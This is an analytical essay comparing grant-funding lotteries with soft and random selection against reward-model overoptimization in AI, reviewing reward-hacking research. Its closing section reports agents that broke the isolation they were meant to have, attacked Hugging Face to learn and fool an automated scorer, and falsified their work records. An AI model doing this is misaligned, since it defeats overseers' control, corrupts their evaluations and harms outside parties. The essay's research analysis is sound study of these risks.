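Applications rose quickly after the draw was introduced. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32% more than in the year before. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that by early 2025 a round attracted over 1,100, compared with about 600 before the draw.

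Other causes might explain part of the rise. To allow for them, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in applicant numbers at two other Academy fellowships from the change at the scheme with the draw, and found about 500 extra applicants a year. That is about half the raw difference between the latest rounds and the old ones, perhaps because their figure averages over earlier years or because interest was growing anyway.

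The new applicants don't all seem to have been weak. About 60% of applications have passed the threshold in every round since the change. In a round of 1,100, that is about 660, which is more than the total received before. Unless assessors have lowered their standard, the Academy now receives more fundable proposals than it used to. But it hasn't published the share that would have passed under the old system, so nobody can tell whether average quality fell.

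Total effort may have risen as well. If 70% more people apply, as the Academy estimates, each must spend more than 41% less time for the total time spent applying to fall. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* says that proposals no longer need checking and editing "time and time again", but gives no measurements. Assessors have more applications to read, though they only have to give yes-or-no answers about each.

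A draw also gives applicants a reason to keep entering the same proposal. The Academy limits each researcher to one application per round. Researchers can resubmit a failed proposal once, after sitting out at least one round. Those who lost the draw can resubmit their proposal unchanged, but it has to pass the threshold again, and the Academy warns that it might not. Publishing how many of these proposals passed again would show how reliable the threshold is.

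The applicants and winners have also become more diverse.

| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| All non-white applicants, after four rounds | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% |

The last row, from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), suggests that non-white applicants used to win less often than others and now do about as well. The Academy's figures for Asian researchers show much less of this change, since their shares of applications and awards both rose by six points. In those figures, the main change was in who applied. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that the draw had a "signalling effect" on people who had previously ruled themselves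 out. A funder might get some of the same effect by announcing a different reform that researchers considered fair.

### Matching the design to the reason

A funder that mainly wants to spare its panel from making very fine distinctions can hold a lottery among only the proposals near the funding line, as in Switzerland. This lowers quality only slightly, but the funder should expect arguments about who gets into the pool. If the funder is worried that one reviewer can decide a case, the Clipped Linear Lottery is better, provided there are enough reviewers to keep the pool reasonably narrow. MERIT suits a funder that doesn't trust any statistical model of its reviewers and wants to guard against the worst case, but it is the hardest of the three to explain to applicants.

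Giving every proposal above a modest threshold the same chance, as the British Academy does, makes the most sense for reducing the effort spent on polishing proposals or for attracting new applicants. Drawing lots before the full review may save more money. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links doing so to a lower estimated economic cost in a German scheme. Equal chances also make it easiest to learn what grants achieve. If chances vary, researchers have to weight each proposal by its known chance of winning, and they can't learn anything from proposals that were certain to win or lose.

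To protect against cases where the highest scores belong to the worst options, a flat draw over everything above the threshold is a better choice, because it reduces those options' chance of winning to that of any other entrant. A quantilizer limits the harm they can do in the same way when every option has the same base probability. The Clipped Linear Lottery, the Swiss rule and MERIT would still favour them, because the first never gives a higher-scoring proposal a lower chance than a lower-scoring one, and the other two fund the clearest leaders outright.

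## Does softer or random selection help against learned reward models?

Softer selection can recover some of the quality lost by selecting too hard with a flawed reward model, but drawing fewer samples can often recover about as much. There is little evidence that the randomness itself helps.

### How true reward rises and then falls

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know each output's true reward, meaning how well it does on the true objective. Paying people for enough judgements is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from about 90,000 comparisons. They then selected answers with the small models and scored those answers with the large one.

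The true reward first rose and then fell as selection got stronger. For best-of-n, the gain over a single unselected answer followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary answers. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

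On this curve, drawing too many samples is a fairly minor mistake. If the gain peaks at n = 100, a developer who draws 1,000 samples keeps about 92% of the maximum gain, while one who draws ten keeps about 86%. The gain would not disappear until n reached about five million. A reward model with worse errors among its highest-scoring outputs could fail much more suddenly.

Larger reward models and more training data both increased true reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

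Maximizing a proxy harder doesn't always lower the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compared true and proxy rewards in 30,400 tests on small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves around. They made the agent's choices less random as they increased the pressure to maximize the proxy. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward ended up below its peak. In the rest, no softer setting did better than the strongest one. That share depends on which proxies they chose to test, but softening a choice lowers the true reward when the proxy is good enough.

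### Finding the right amount of softness

Khalaf and colleagues explain why true reward rises and then falls as n grows by ranking answers by proxy score, from percentile 0 to 1. A small increase in n makes best-of-n less likely to return answers below percentile e<sup>−1/n</sup> and more likely to return those above it. That boundary is at about the 90th percentile when n is 10 and the 99th when n is 100. More samples therefore help as long as the answers above the boundary have a higher true reward, on a weighted average, than those below. If true reward increases with the proxy score up to some percentile and decreases after it, the average true reward of best-of-n can switch from rising to falling only once as n grows.

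Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any true reward with an upper limit, which is too strong. Suppose the only good answers lie between the 30th and 50th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 99th and 99.5th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then turns twice, going from 20.5% with one sample to 4% with seven, 25% with 140 and less than 1% with 1,000. The theorem holds if true reward turns at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That may be common, but a developer should check the whole curve.

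Soft best-of-n lets the developer keep n fixed and adjust how sharply the draw favours high scores. It gives each sampled answer a weight of e<sup>λ × score</sup>. At λ = 0 every sampled answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, sets λ in three steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.
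2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Find the setting at which slightly stronger selection would stop raising the average true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is where proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects.

HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a stronger reward model or a language model judge that would be too expensive to use on every answer. Any errors in those scores will carry over into the setting HedgeTune chooses. A developer could also use the scores to retrain the reward model, which might help more than softening the selection.

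In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with the same number. One would expect best-of-n to start doing badly at about this point, because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%.

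They then trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They tested these models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where overoptimization occurred, tuned soft selection reached the peak true reward and stayed there. HedgeTune also found the number of samples at which ordinary best-of-n peaked. In runs where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

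### A robot with a flawed verifier

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested soft selection in simulation with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. "Reward hacking" is another name for overoptimization. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times. The tasks included placing an object while avoiding obstacles or a simulated human hand.

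At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the chosen sequence. Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They counted a run as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without violating any safety constraint.

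| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Runs with a violation, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%. Hard selection with a flawed verifier was therefore still slightly better than no selection on average, but it caused harm in some groups of tasks. In the most difficult tasks near people, when the arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, but this decline persisted when they ran more repetitions.

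The improvements from soft selection are promising but uncertain. Each of the two larger gains is about 1.5 standard errors. Khattar and colleagues also tried four levels of softness on the same 60 cases, and the table shows the best level for each error. Even if all four were no better than hard selection, the best would have looked up to about two points better by luck. The softest setting lost most of the gain from selection, so the level matters, and the best level differed between the three errors.

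Soft selection with a flawed verifier did better than hard selection with a perfect verifier, where 49.8% of runs were completed safely. This is hard to explain as protection against the verifier's errors. Even the perfect verifier evaluates only the next five control steps, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task. Some variation might also help a robot stop repeating an unhelpful movement, or the difference might be chance. Testing soft selection with the perfect verifier would help distinguish these explanations.

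### When does best-of-n fail?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far a reward model's ordinary accuracy protects best-of-n. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most n × e², and the average error is at most

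√n × e.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an e of 0.05 allows an average error of 0.2 when n is 16 and 0.5 when n is 100. Real errors may be far smaller, but Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases.

Too few samples are also a problem, because they may not include a good answer. The number needed depends on coverage, which measures how readily the original model produces good answers. If one answer in fifty is correct, a developer needs well over fifty samples to be fairly sure of getting one. The number of samples, n, must therefore be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to limit errors. In some cases no n does both well, and even with the best n the loss shrinks only in proportion to e<sup>2/3</sup>, whereas the best possible rule has a loss proportional to e. For a reward model with an e of 0.01, ignoring constants, those losses are about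 0.046 and 0.01.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these two jobs and also chooses at random. Answers with a proxy score below a floor are never chosen, and above the floor the chance of being chosen rises linearly with the score, much as in the Clipped Linear Lottery for grants. A separate caution setting determines the floor and limits how much the method can raise any answer's probability. Once there are enough samples to carry out the random choice accurately, taking more doesn't raise this limit, so the guarantee doesn't get worse.

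For example, if scores are percentiles and the limit is ten, the rule draws from the top 20% of answers, and the answers it picks have an average percentile of 0.933. That is between the averages for best-of-10 (0.909) and a quantilizer with the same limit (0.95).

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-8,192 on several benchmarks. The table shows how much each rule changed the accuracy of a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics problems.

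| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new rule prevented the decline with the weakest reward model but gave no advantage with the two strongest. Replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest helped much more than changing the selection rule. Across three benchmarks, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons with Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

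The comparison also favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best caution setting but did not tune n for best-of-n. They suggest that, under their theory, well-tuned best-of-n should be nearly optimal on benchmarks like theirs, which mark answers only as right or wrong. The gap between the two methods might be larger on tasks such as judging a whole proof.

### Alternatives that still take the top option

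A developer can also change the scores and still pick the highest-scoring answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those in training, so a large error is a sign that the reward model may be unreliable there. Training this network requires prompts but no human ratings.

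They tested the penalty with up to 512 samples per question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Best-of-n at its best n | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with penalty | Most typical of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

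The penalty prevented much of the damage at 512 samples on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues had trained the second network, it also beat the best result possible from tuning n alone. It did not do so on the other two benchmarks, where ignoring the reward model and returning the answer with the smallest penalty worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model. This suggests that the reward model was doing more harm than good there.

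Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked an answer very high even though it was long, wrong and not in the required format. In another, for a different question, it ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th of 1,000, and subtracting the penalty moved that answer to first place. Even so, the penalty has an advantage over drawing fewer samples, because it can move a suspicious answer out of first place while keeping the benefit of a large pool.

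Another approach is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and uses, for example, the average or the lowest score. Averaging four models halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but it doesn't correct an error they all share, such as overrating long answers. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the methods tried with varying success, and Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and co-authors whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

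Khattar and colleagues tried recalibration, which reweights the verifier's separate safety and progress scores. They fitted the weights using accurate scores from the unmodified simulator, so this method also needs information about the true objective. They then compared the new and old weights, using soft selection with both.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, old → new weights | Runs with a violation, old → new weights |
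|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Noisy object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

Recalibration made the robot clearly worse in the first case, where positions were noisy. The fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and the robot then finished more tasks but violated more constraints. For the first two errors, the weights were fitted on only three of the task cases, which may be too few for them to work on the other 57.

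Rejecting every action that looks unsafe isn't enough either. When Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions with noisy positions, it still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. Having more candidates made it more likely that one would score well because the verifier had missed the danger.

### Is it the randomness that helps?

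Soft selection both weakens selection and makes the choice random. To separate these effects, suppose true reward equals the proxy percentile up to the 95th percentile, then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. A developer who knows this can tune each selection rule to maximize average true reward.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One unselected answer | none | 0.48 |
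| Soft selection from a very large pool | λ = 7 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 0.72 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | draw from the top 37% | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.22 | 0.78 |

Without tuning, best-of-50 would average only 0.34, so every tuned rule is a large improvement. But soft selection from a huge pool does slightly worse than taking the top answer of six. For percentile scores, the two rules return nearly the same range of answers when λ is close to n, so the developer could get about the same result from six samples as from thousands.

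The quantilizer does better because it never returns an answer from below its cutoff. But always returning the tenth-best of a hundred answers, with no random draw, would easily beat it. This rule would average about 0.90, because the tenth-best answer is nearly always good and rarely in the top 5%. A developer with enough true-reward data to run HedgeTune could often use that data to find a similar fixed rule.

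*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest experimental test of randomness itself. It tested two rules that combine the proxy score with a penalty, each in two versions. One version returned the single best answer, and the other drew an answer from the best probability distribution. Each rule was tested with five reward models on three sets of prompts, giving 15 comparisons, with 128 answers per prompt and a sixth reward model as the true objective.

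The first rule used a KL penalty, and its random version did worse than the fixed version in all 15 cases. However, the two versions differed in more than randomness, because tuning always chose the weakest available penalty for the fixed version but chose the strongest in 11 cases for the random version. The random version also weighted answers by their probability under the language model, which tends to favour short ones. In ten cases it did worse than returning a single unselected answer.

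The second rule penalised answers whose meaning was far from that of the other samples. This is a somewhat better test, though Ichihara and colleagues again tuned the two versions separately. The random version did worse in nine cases, better in four and equally well in two. Its win rate against best-of-128 was at most half a percentage point higher than the non-random version's, and at worst 11 points lower. Randomness therefore gave no visible benefit here and sometimes hurt performance.

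A single unselected answer did better than ordinary best-of-128 in only one of the 15 comparisons, where the proxy's correlation with the true objective was 0.09. With the most accurate reward model, an unselected answer beat best-of-128 at most 7% of the time.

The other experiments give less direct evidence. Yu and colleagues found it hard to outperform best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism when n was well chosen, which suggests that much of the method's advantage comes from limiting selection. The robot study would be more informative if it compared soft selection with hard selection at the best number of candidates for each error, instead of at 75.

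None of these studies tests Taylor's quantilizer. Researchers could do so without generating new text by using the existing dataset from Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all with true scores from a larger reward model. They could compare best-of-10 with a random pick from the top 100 of 1,000 answers, since both rules make any answer at most ten times as likely as ordinary sampling would. They should also count how often each rule returns a very bad answer, because the quantilizer's guarantee concerns harm, not average quality.

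## How far does the evidence from grants carry over to AI?

Grant lotteries are useful evidence about how much is lost by choosing at random when differences between top scores mean little. They provide almost no evidence about whether choosing at random would stop an AI system from exploiting its score, mainly because funders select much less intensely than AI developers do.

### The lottery drum as a quantilizer

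A partial lottery can be read as a quantilizer in which the applications are the base distribution, the reviewers supply the ranking, and q is the share of applications that enter the draw. This reading fits an even draw among all proposals above a threshold, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* describes as the most common design. It doesn't fit the Swiss draw, which leaves out the best proposals because they have already won funding.

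Walsweer reports that 85 of the 594 applications in the first German round with a draw were entered into it, so q, the share entered, was about 0.14. An application could therefore be at most about seven times (594 ÷ 85) as likely to win a drawn award as it would have been in a draw among all 594. Suppose 1% of the applications, about six, had been worthless in a way that reviewers tend to miss. Even if all six had entered the draw, they would have won an average of 1.2 of the 17 drawn awards, or about 7%. Calculated the same way, the limit is 4.6 times for New Zealand's first seven Explorer rounds and 1.7 times for the British Academy, where about 60% of applications pass the threshold.

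Funding strictly by rank is also a form of quantilizing, with q equal to the success rate. It can make a proposal at most 1/q times as likely to win as a draw among all applicants would. For the German jury's own 17 picks, that limit was about 35 (594 ÷ 17), so the six worthless proposals could have taken 35% of those picks. The draw therefore lowered a limit that already existed. The European Research Council's latest Starting Grant call, for early-career researchers, attracted 7,710 applications and should fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Its limit is therefore about 20 even without a lottery, while best-of-n with 60,000 samples has a limit of 60,000.

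The German limit of seven holds only if every application in the draw has the same chance of winning and the harm from one award does not depend on which others win. Worthless applications must also be rare, because if they made up 20% of the total, a limit of seven would rule out nothing.

The hardest assumption to meet is that applicants don't react to the rule. Someone who submits 20 versions of a weak idea makes it 20 times as common in the base distribution, and the limit of seven then applies to that larger share. NIH now limits each lead researcher to six applications a year and bars applications substantially written by AI (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025).

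The base distribution is changing anyway. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated from word patterns how much of each US grant abstract a language model had written or revised. Among grants by the same researcher, those with heavy AI involvement were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. When the team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, their closeness to earlier grants barely changed, so the difference probably lies in the ideas and not just the wording. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, since researchers may use AI more for their safer projects.

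### Two kinds of selection compared

| | Grants | AI outputs chosen by a learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Hundreds to thousands per round | A handful to tens of thousands per prompt, and far more in training |
| Who produces them | Many separate researchers, some using AI | Usually one model, which training may have adapted to the score |
| Errors at extreme scores | Little sign that the top proposals are worse | Wrong answers can outscore right ones |
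| Harm from one bad choice | Mostly the money and time wasted | Anything from a poor answer to a cyberattack |
| Repeated choices | A few rounds a year, mostly of unrelated projects | Huge numbers of separate answers, or long chains of linked actions |
| Can the chooser buy better information? | More reviewers help slowly, and results take years | Often cheaply if a computer can check the answer, otherwise with human ratings |

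### Do small differences in score mean as little in AI?

The information claim holds fairly well for grants near the funding line, where a few percentile points predict very little. But a funder with a hundred awards only needs to find the best hundred proposals, and their order doesn't matter because they all win. Best-of-n returns a single answer, so the order at the very top determines which one it returns.

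Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that reinforcement learning also depends mostly on the top of the ranking. With a KL penalty, the ideal trained model produces each answer in proportion to its original probability times

e<sup>score ÷ β</sup>,

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If scores are percentiles from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained model's answers come from the original model's top tenth, and fewer than one in 10,000 come from its bottom tenth. A reward model can therefore misjudge most poor answers and do little damage, but errors among the best answers are very costly.

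Grant scores and reward models also have different kinds of error. Much of the error in grant scores comes from which reviewers happen to read a proposal, so adding reviewers helps. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't help. If the model overrates a certain style, it does so for every user, whereas a funder with hundreds of awards can expect much of its reviewers' random error to average out. A developer therefore can't use NIH's reliability figures to judge how far to trust a reward model.

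A developer may also be able to make the score better at telling strong answers apart. Zhang and colleagues gave each prompt a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and had a second model check which criteria an answer met. They refined the rubrics by asking a language model what distinguished one strong answer from another. On medical questions, training with the initial rubrics produced answers that beat those of a stronger model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%.

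The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so part of the gain could reflect that model's biases. Scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. A grant panel has no comparably quick way to learn which of two excellent proposals is better, so the difficulty of telling the best options apart is a stronger argument for a lottery in research funding than in AI.

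### What would a draw cost?

The cost claim carries over as arithmetic, but the answer can be very different. With a hundred normally distributed options, a random pick from the top ten instead of the top scorer loses

0.78 × correlation between score and true value

standard deviations of true value. For NIH scores and later citations, the estimated correlation of 0.19 across all applications gives a loss of about 0.15. A reward model with a correlation of 0.8 would lose about 0.62, four times as much. The evidence that grant lotteries are cheap is therefore partly evidence that grant scores are poor predictors, and a developer with a better score should expect to pay more.

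A draw saves funders time and treats applicants fairly, but these benefits mostly don't offset this drawback for a developer. The reward model has already scored all sixteen of the language model's answers, so a draw saves little time, and nobody owes the answers fair treatment.

The saving in applicants' effort has a closer counterpart in AI, because a model in training adapts to its reward much as applicants adapt to a funder's rules. Readers discussing *When to use quantilization*, an online essay on Taylor's method, considered teachers paid by their students' test scores. If pay depends only on whether the scores reach a threshold, a good teacher can succeed without teaching to the test, but a weak one still has a reason to do it. One commenter warned that all the teachers might still exploit the test as far as they could. A pass mark in AI training would have the same weakness, since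 an answer that passes by cheating gets the same reward as an honest one.

### Why funders wouldn't see the danger

The protection claim requires the top scorers to be worse than the options just below them. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen even when a score is right on average. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, but right answers have the higher average and wrong answers the wider spread. With few samples, the higher average usually wins. With enough samples, the wider spread wins, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the top wrong answer catches up at about

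n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose half of all answers are right, right answers score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The formula gives n = 90. This is only a rough guide, because in this example half of the top one in 740 answers are still right. The exact shares are:

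| Answers kept | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Top 1 in 5 | 77% |
| Top 1 in 20 | 75% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| Top 1 in 60,000 | 9% |

This score would work well for a funder that accepts between one in five and one in 20 applications, and the funder might find nothing wrong with it in decades of grant records. A developer who used the same score to select one answer in 60,000 would nearly always get a wrong one. The table also shows how accurate a quantilizer would be at each value of q. At one in 1,000, drawing at random from the top group is slightly worse than ignoring the score, so the protection comes from selecting less strictly.

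Real reward models show some of this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six of them to score existing sets of 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. They suggest estimating the score distributions of right and wrong answers from the scores alone, and stopping sampling before wrong answers become likely to score highest. This method, which uses no random choice, improved accuracy with a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, in settings where taking more samples reduced it.

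The grant studies contain no clear case of a top group doing worse. At NIH, applications scored in the best few percentiles produced the most cited work, and the German jury's picks did about as well as the projects drawn by lot. At New Zealand's Marsden Fund, lower-ranked teams did slightly better after adjustment for their earlier output, but the top tenth didn't stand out. These results somewhat reassure funders about their own top scorers. They don't count against the claim that random choice protects against overoptimization in AI, because harm from overoptimization could easily go undetected at the level of selectivity funders use.

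The stakes also differ, because most grants are closer to the case where gains can be extreme but losses can't. In that case, a quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee. A failed "Experiment!" project cost the Volkswagen Foundation at most €120,000, while a successful one could have opened a new field. Dangerous experiments would be an exception.

### The case for the analogy

Both scores come from fallible human judgement, and both can reward things that tend to accompany quality. A polished proposal used to signal serious preparation. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that language models weaken this signal by making polish easy to produce, while reviewers still reward it. Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with heavy AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than the same researchers' other proposals, but found no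 such link at NSF. The AI-heavy NIH proposals that won funding also led to about 5% more papers, though not detectably more highly cited ones, so the higher success rate may not be entirely due to gaming.

Reward models can have weaknesses similar to those of grant reviewers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained learned to keep apologising, and training eventually collapsed. Anyone relying on that reward model's scores faces the same problem as someone relying on reviewers who overrate polish.

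The two settings are also becoming more alike, because some funders now use AI to score proposals. In a UK cybersecurity call, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the funder, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash.

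*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six openly available models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 on average with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. They correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. If scores are normally distributed, rejecting the half that such a model scored lowest would eliminate about a third of the applications that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. Yusuf thinks the models might help to find the weakest applications but are too inaccurate to replace experts on the final panel.

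Applicants could respond by using best-of-n themselves. Suppose each applicant writes 100 drafts with a language model, scores them with a copy of the funder's model and submits the best. A funder that accepts one application in 20 is then in effect selecting about one draft in 2,000. A lottery would do little about this, because applicants have done most of the selecting before the funder sees an application. These grants would be much better evidence about AI than today's, because the applicants' hidden search could be extensive enough to expose errors at extreme scores.

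### The case against it

An AI search can reach options unlike anything in the base distribution, including some that attack the scoring process. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any large and varied enough set of options will contain some that work against the chooser, and that these are hard to notice under weak selection. Funders use only weak selection.

AI agents may go to great lengths to influence a score. In July 2026, OpenAI tested whether tens of thousands of agents could exploit known software flaws. Many received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to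 have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents believed that the scorer would check the records of their work for cheating, so they also looked for ways to falsify those records. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Grant applicants may flatter reviewers or exaggerate, but the grant studies include nothing similar to this, so they don't show what happens when candidates try to break into the scoring system.

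Choosing at random among these agents would have given poor protection. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them were attackers. If attacking had earned top scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still have picked an attacker up to 35% of the time. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, so a random choice from that group would very likely have picked an attacker.

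A random draw among the finished runs would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent acts while it is producing its result. A funder can safely collect thousands of proposals before choosing, since writing a bad one harms nobody. To prevent harm by agents, a quantilizer would have to choose among plans before the agents carried them out. The analogy with grants works better for a chatbot that drafts a few dozen answers, none of which can have any effect until a user reads it.

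Grant review also keeps the score largely out of the applicants' control, because reviewers form their opinions separately from the proposal's author. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a situation is only from the reward it observes there, so it has no independent way to check whether that reward is correct. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also check each situation from enough others. If at most three situations produce false reports, seven reports on each situation, all from different situations, are enough, because at least four of them will be true. For example, the robot whose sensor fails in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is really useful. Everitt and colleagues recommend quantilizing when such information isn't available.
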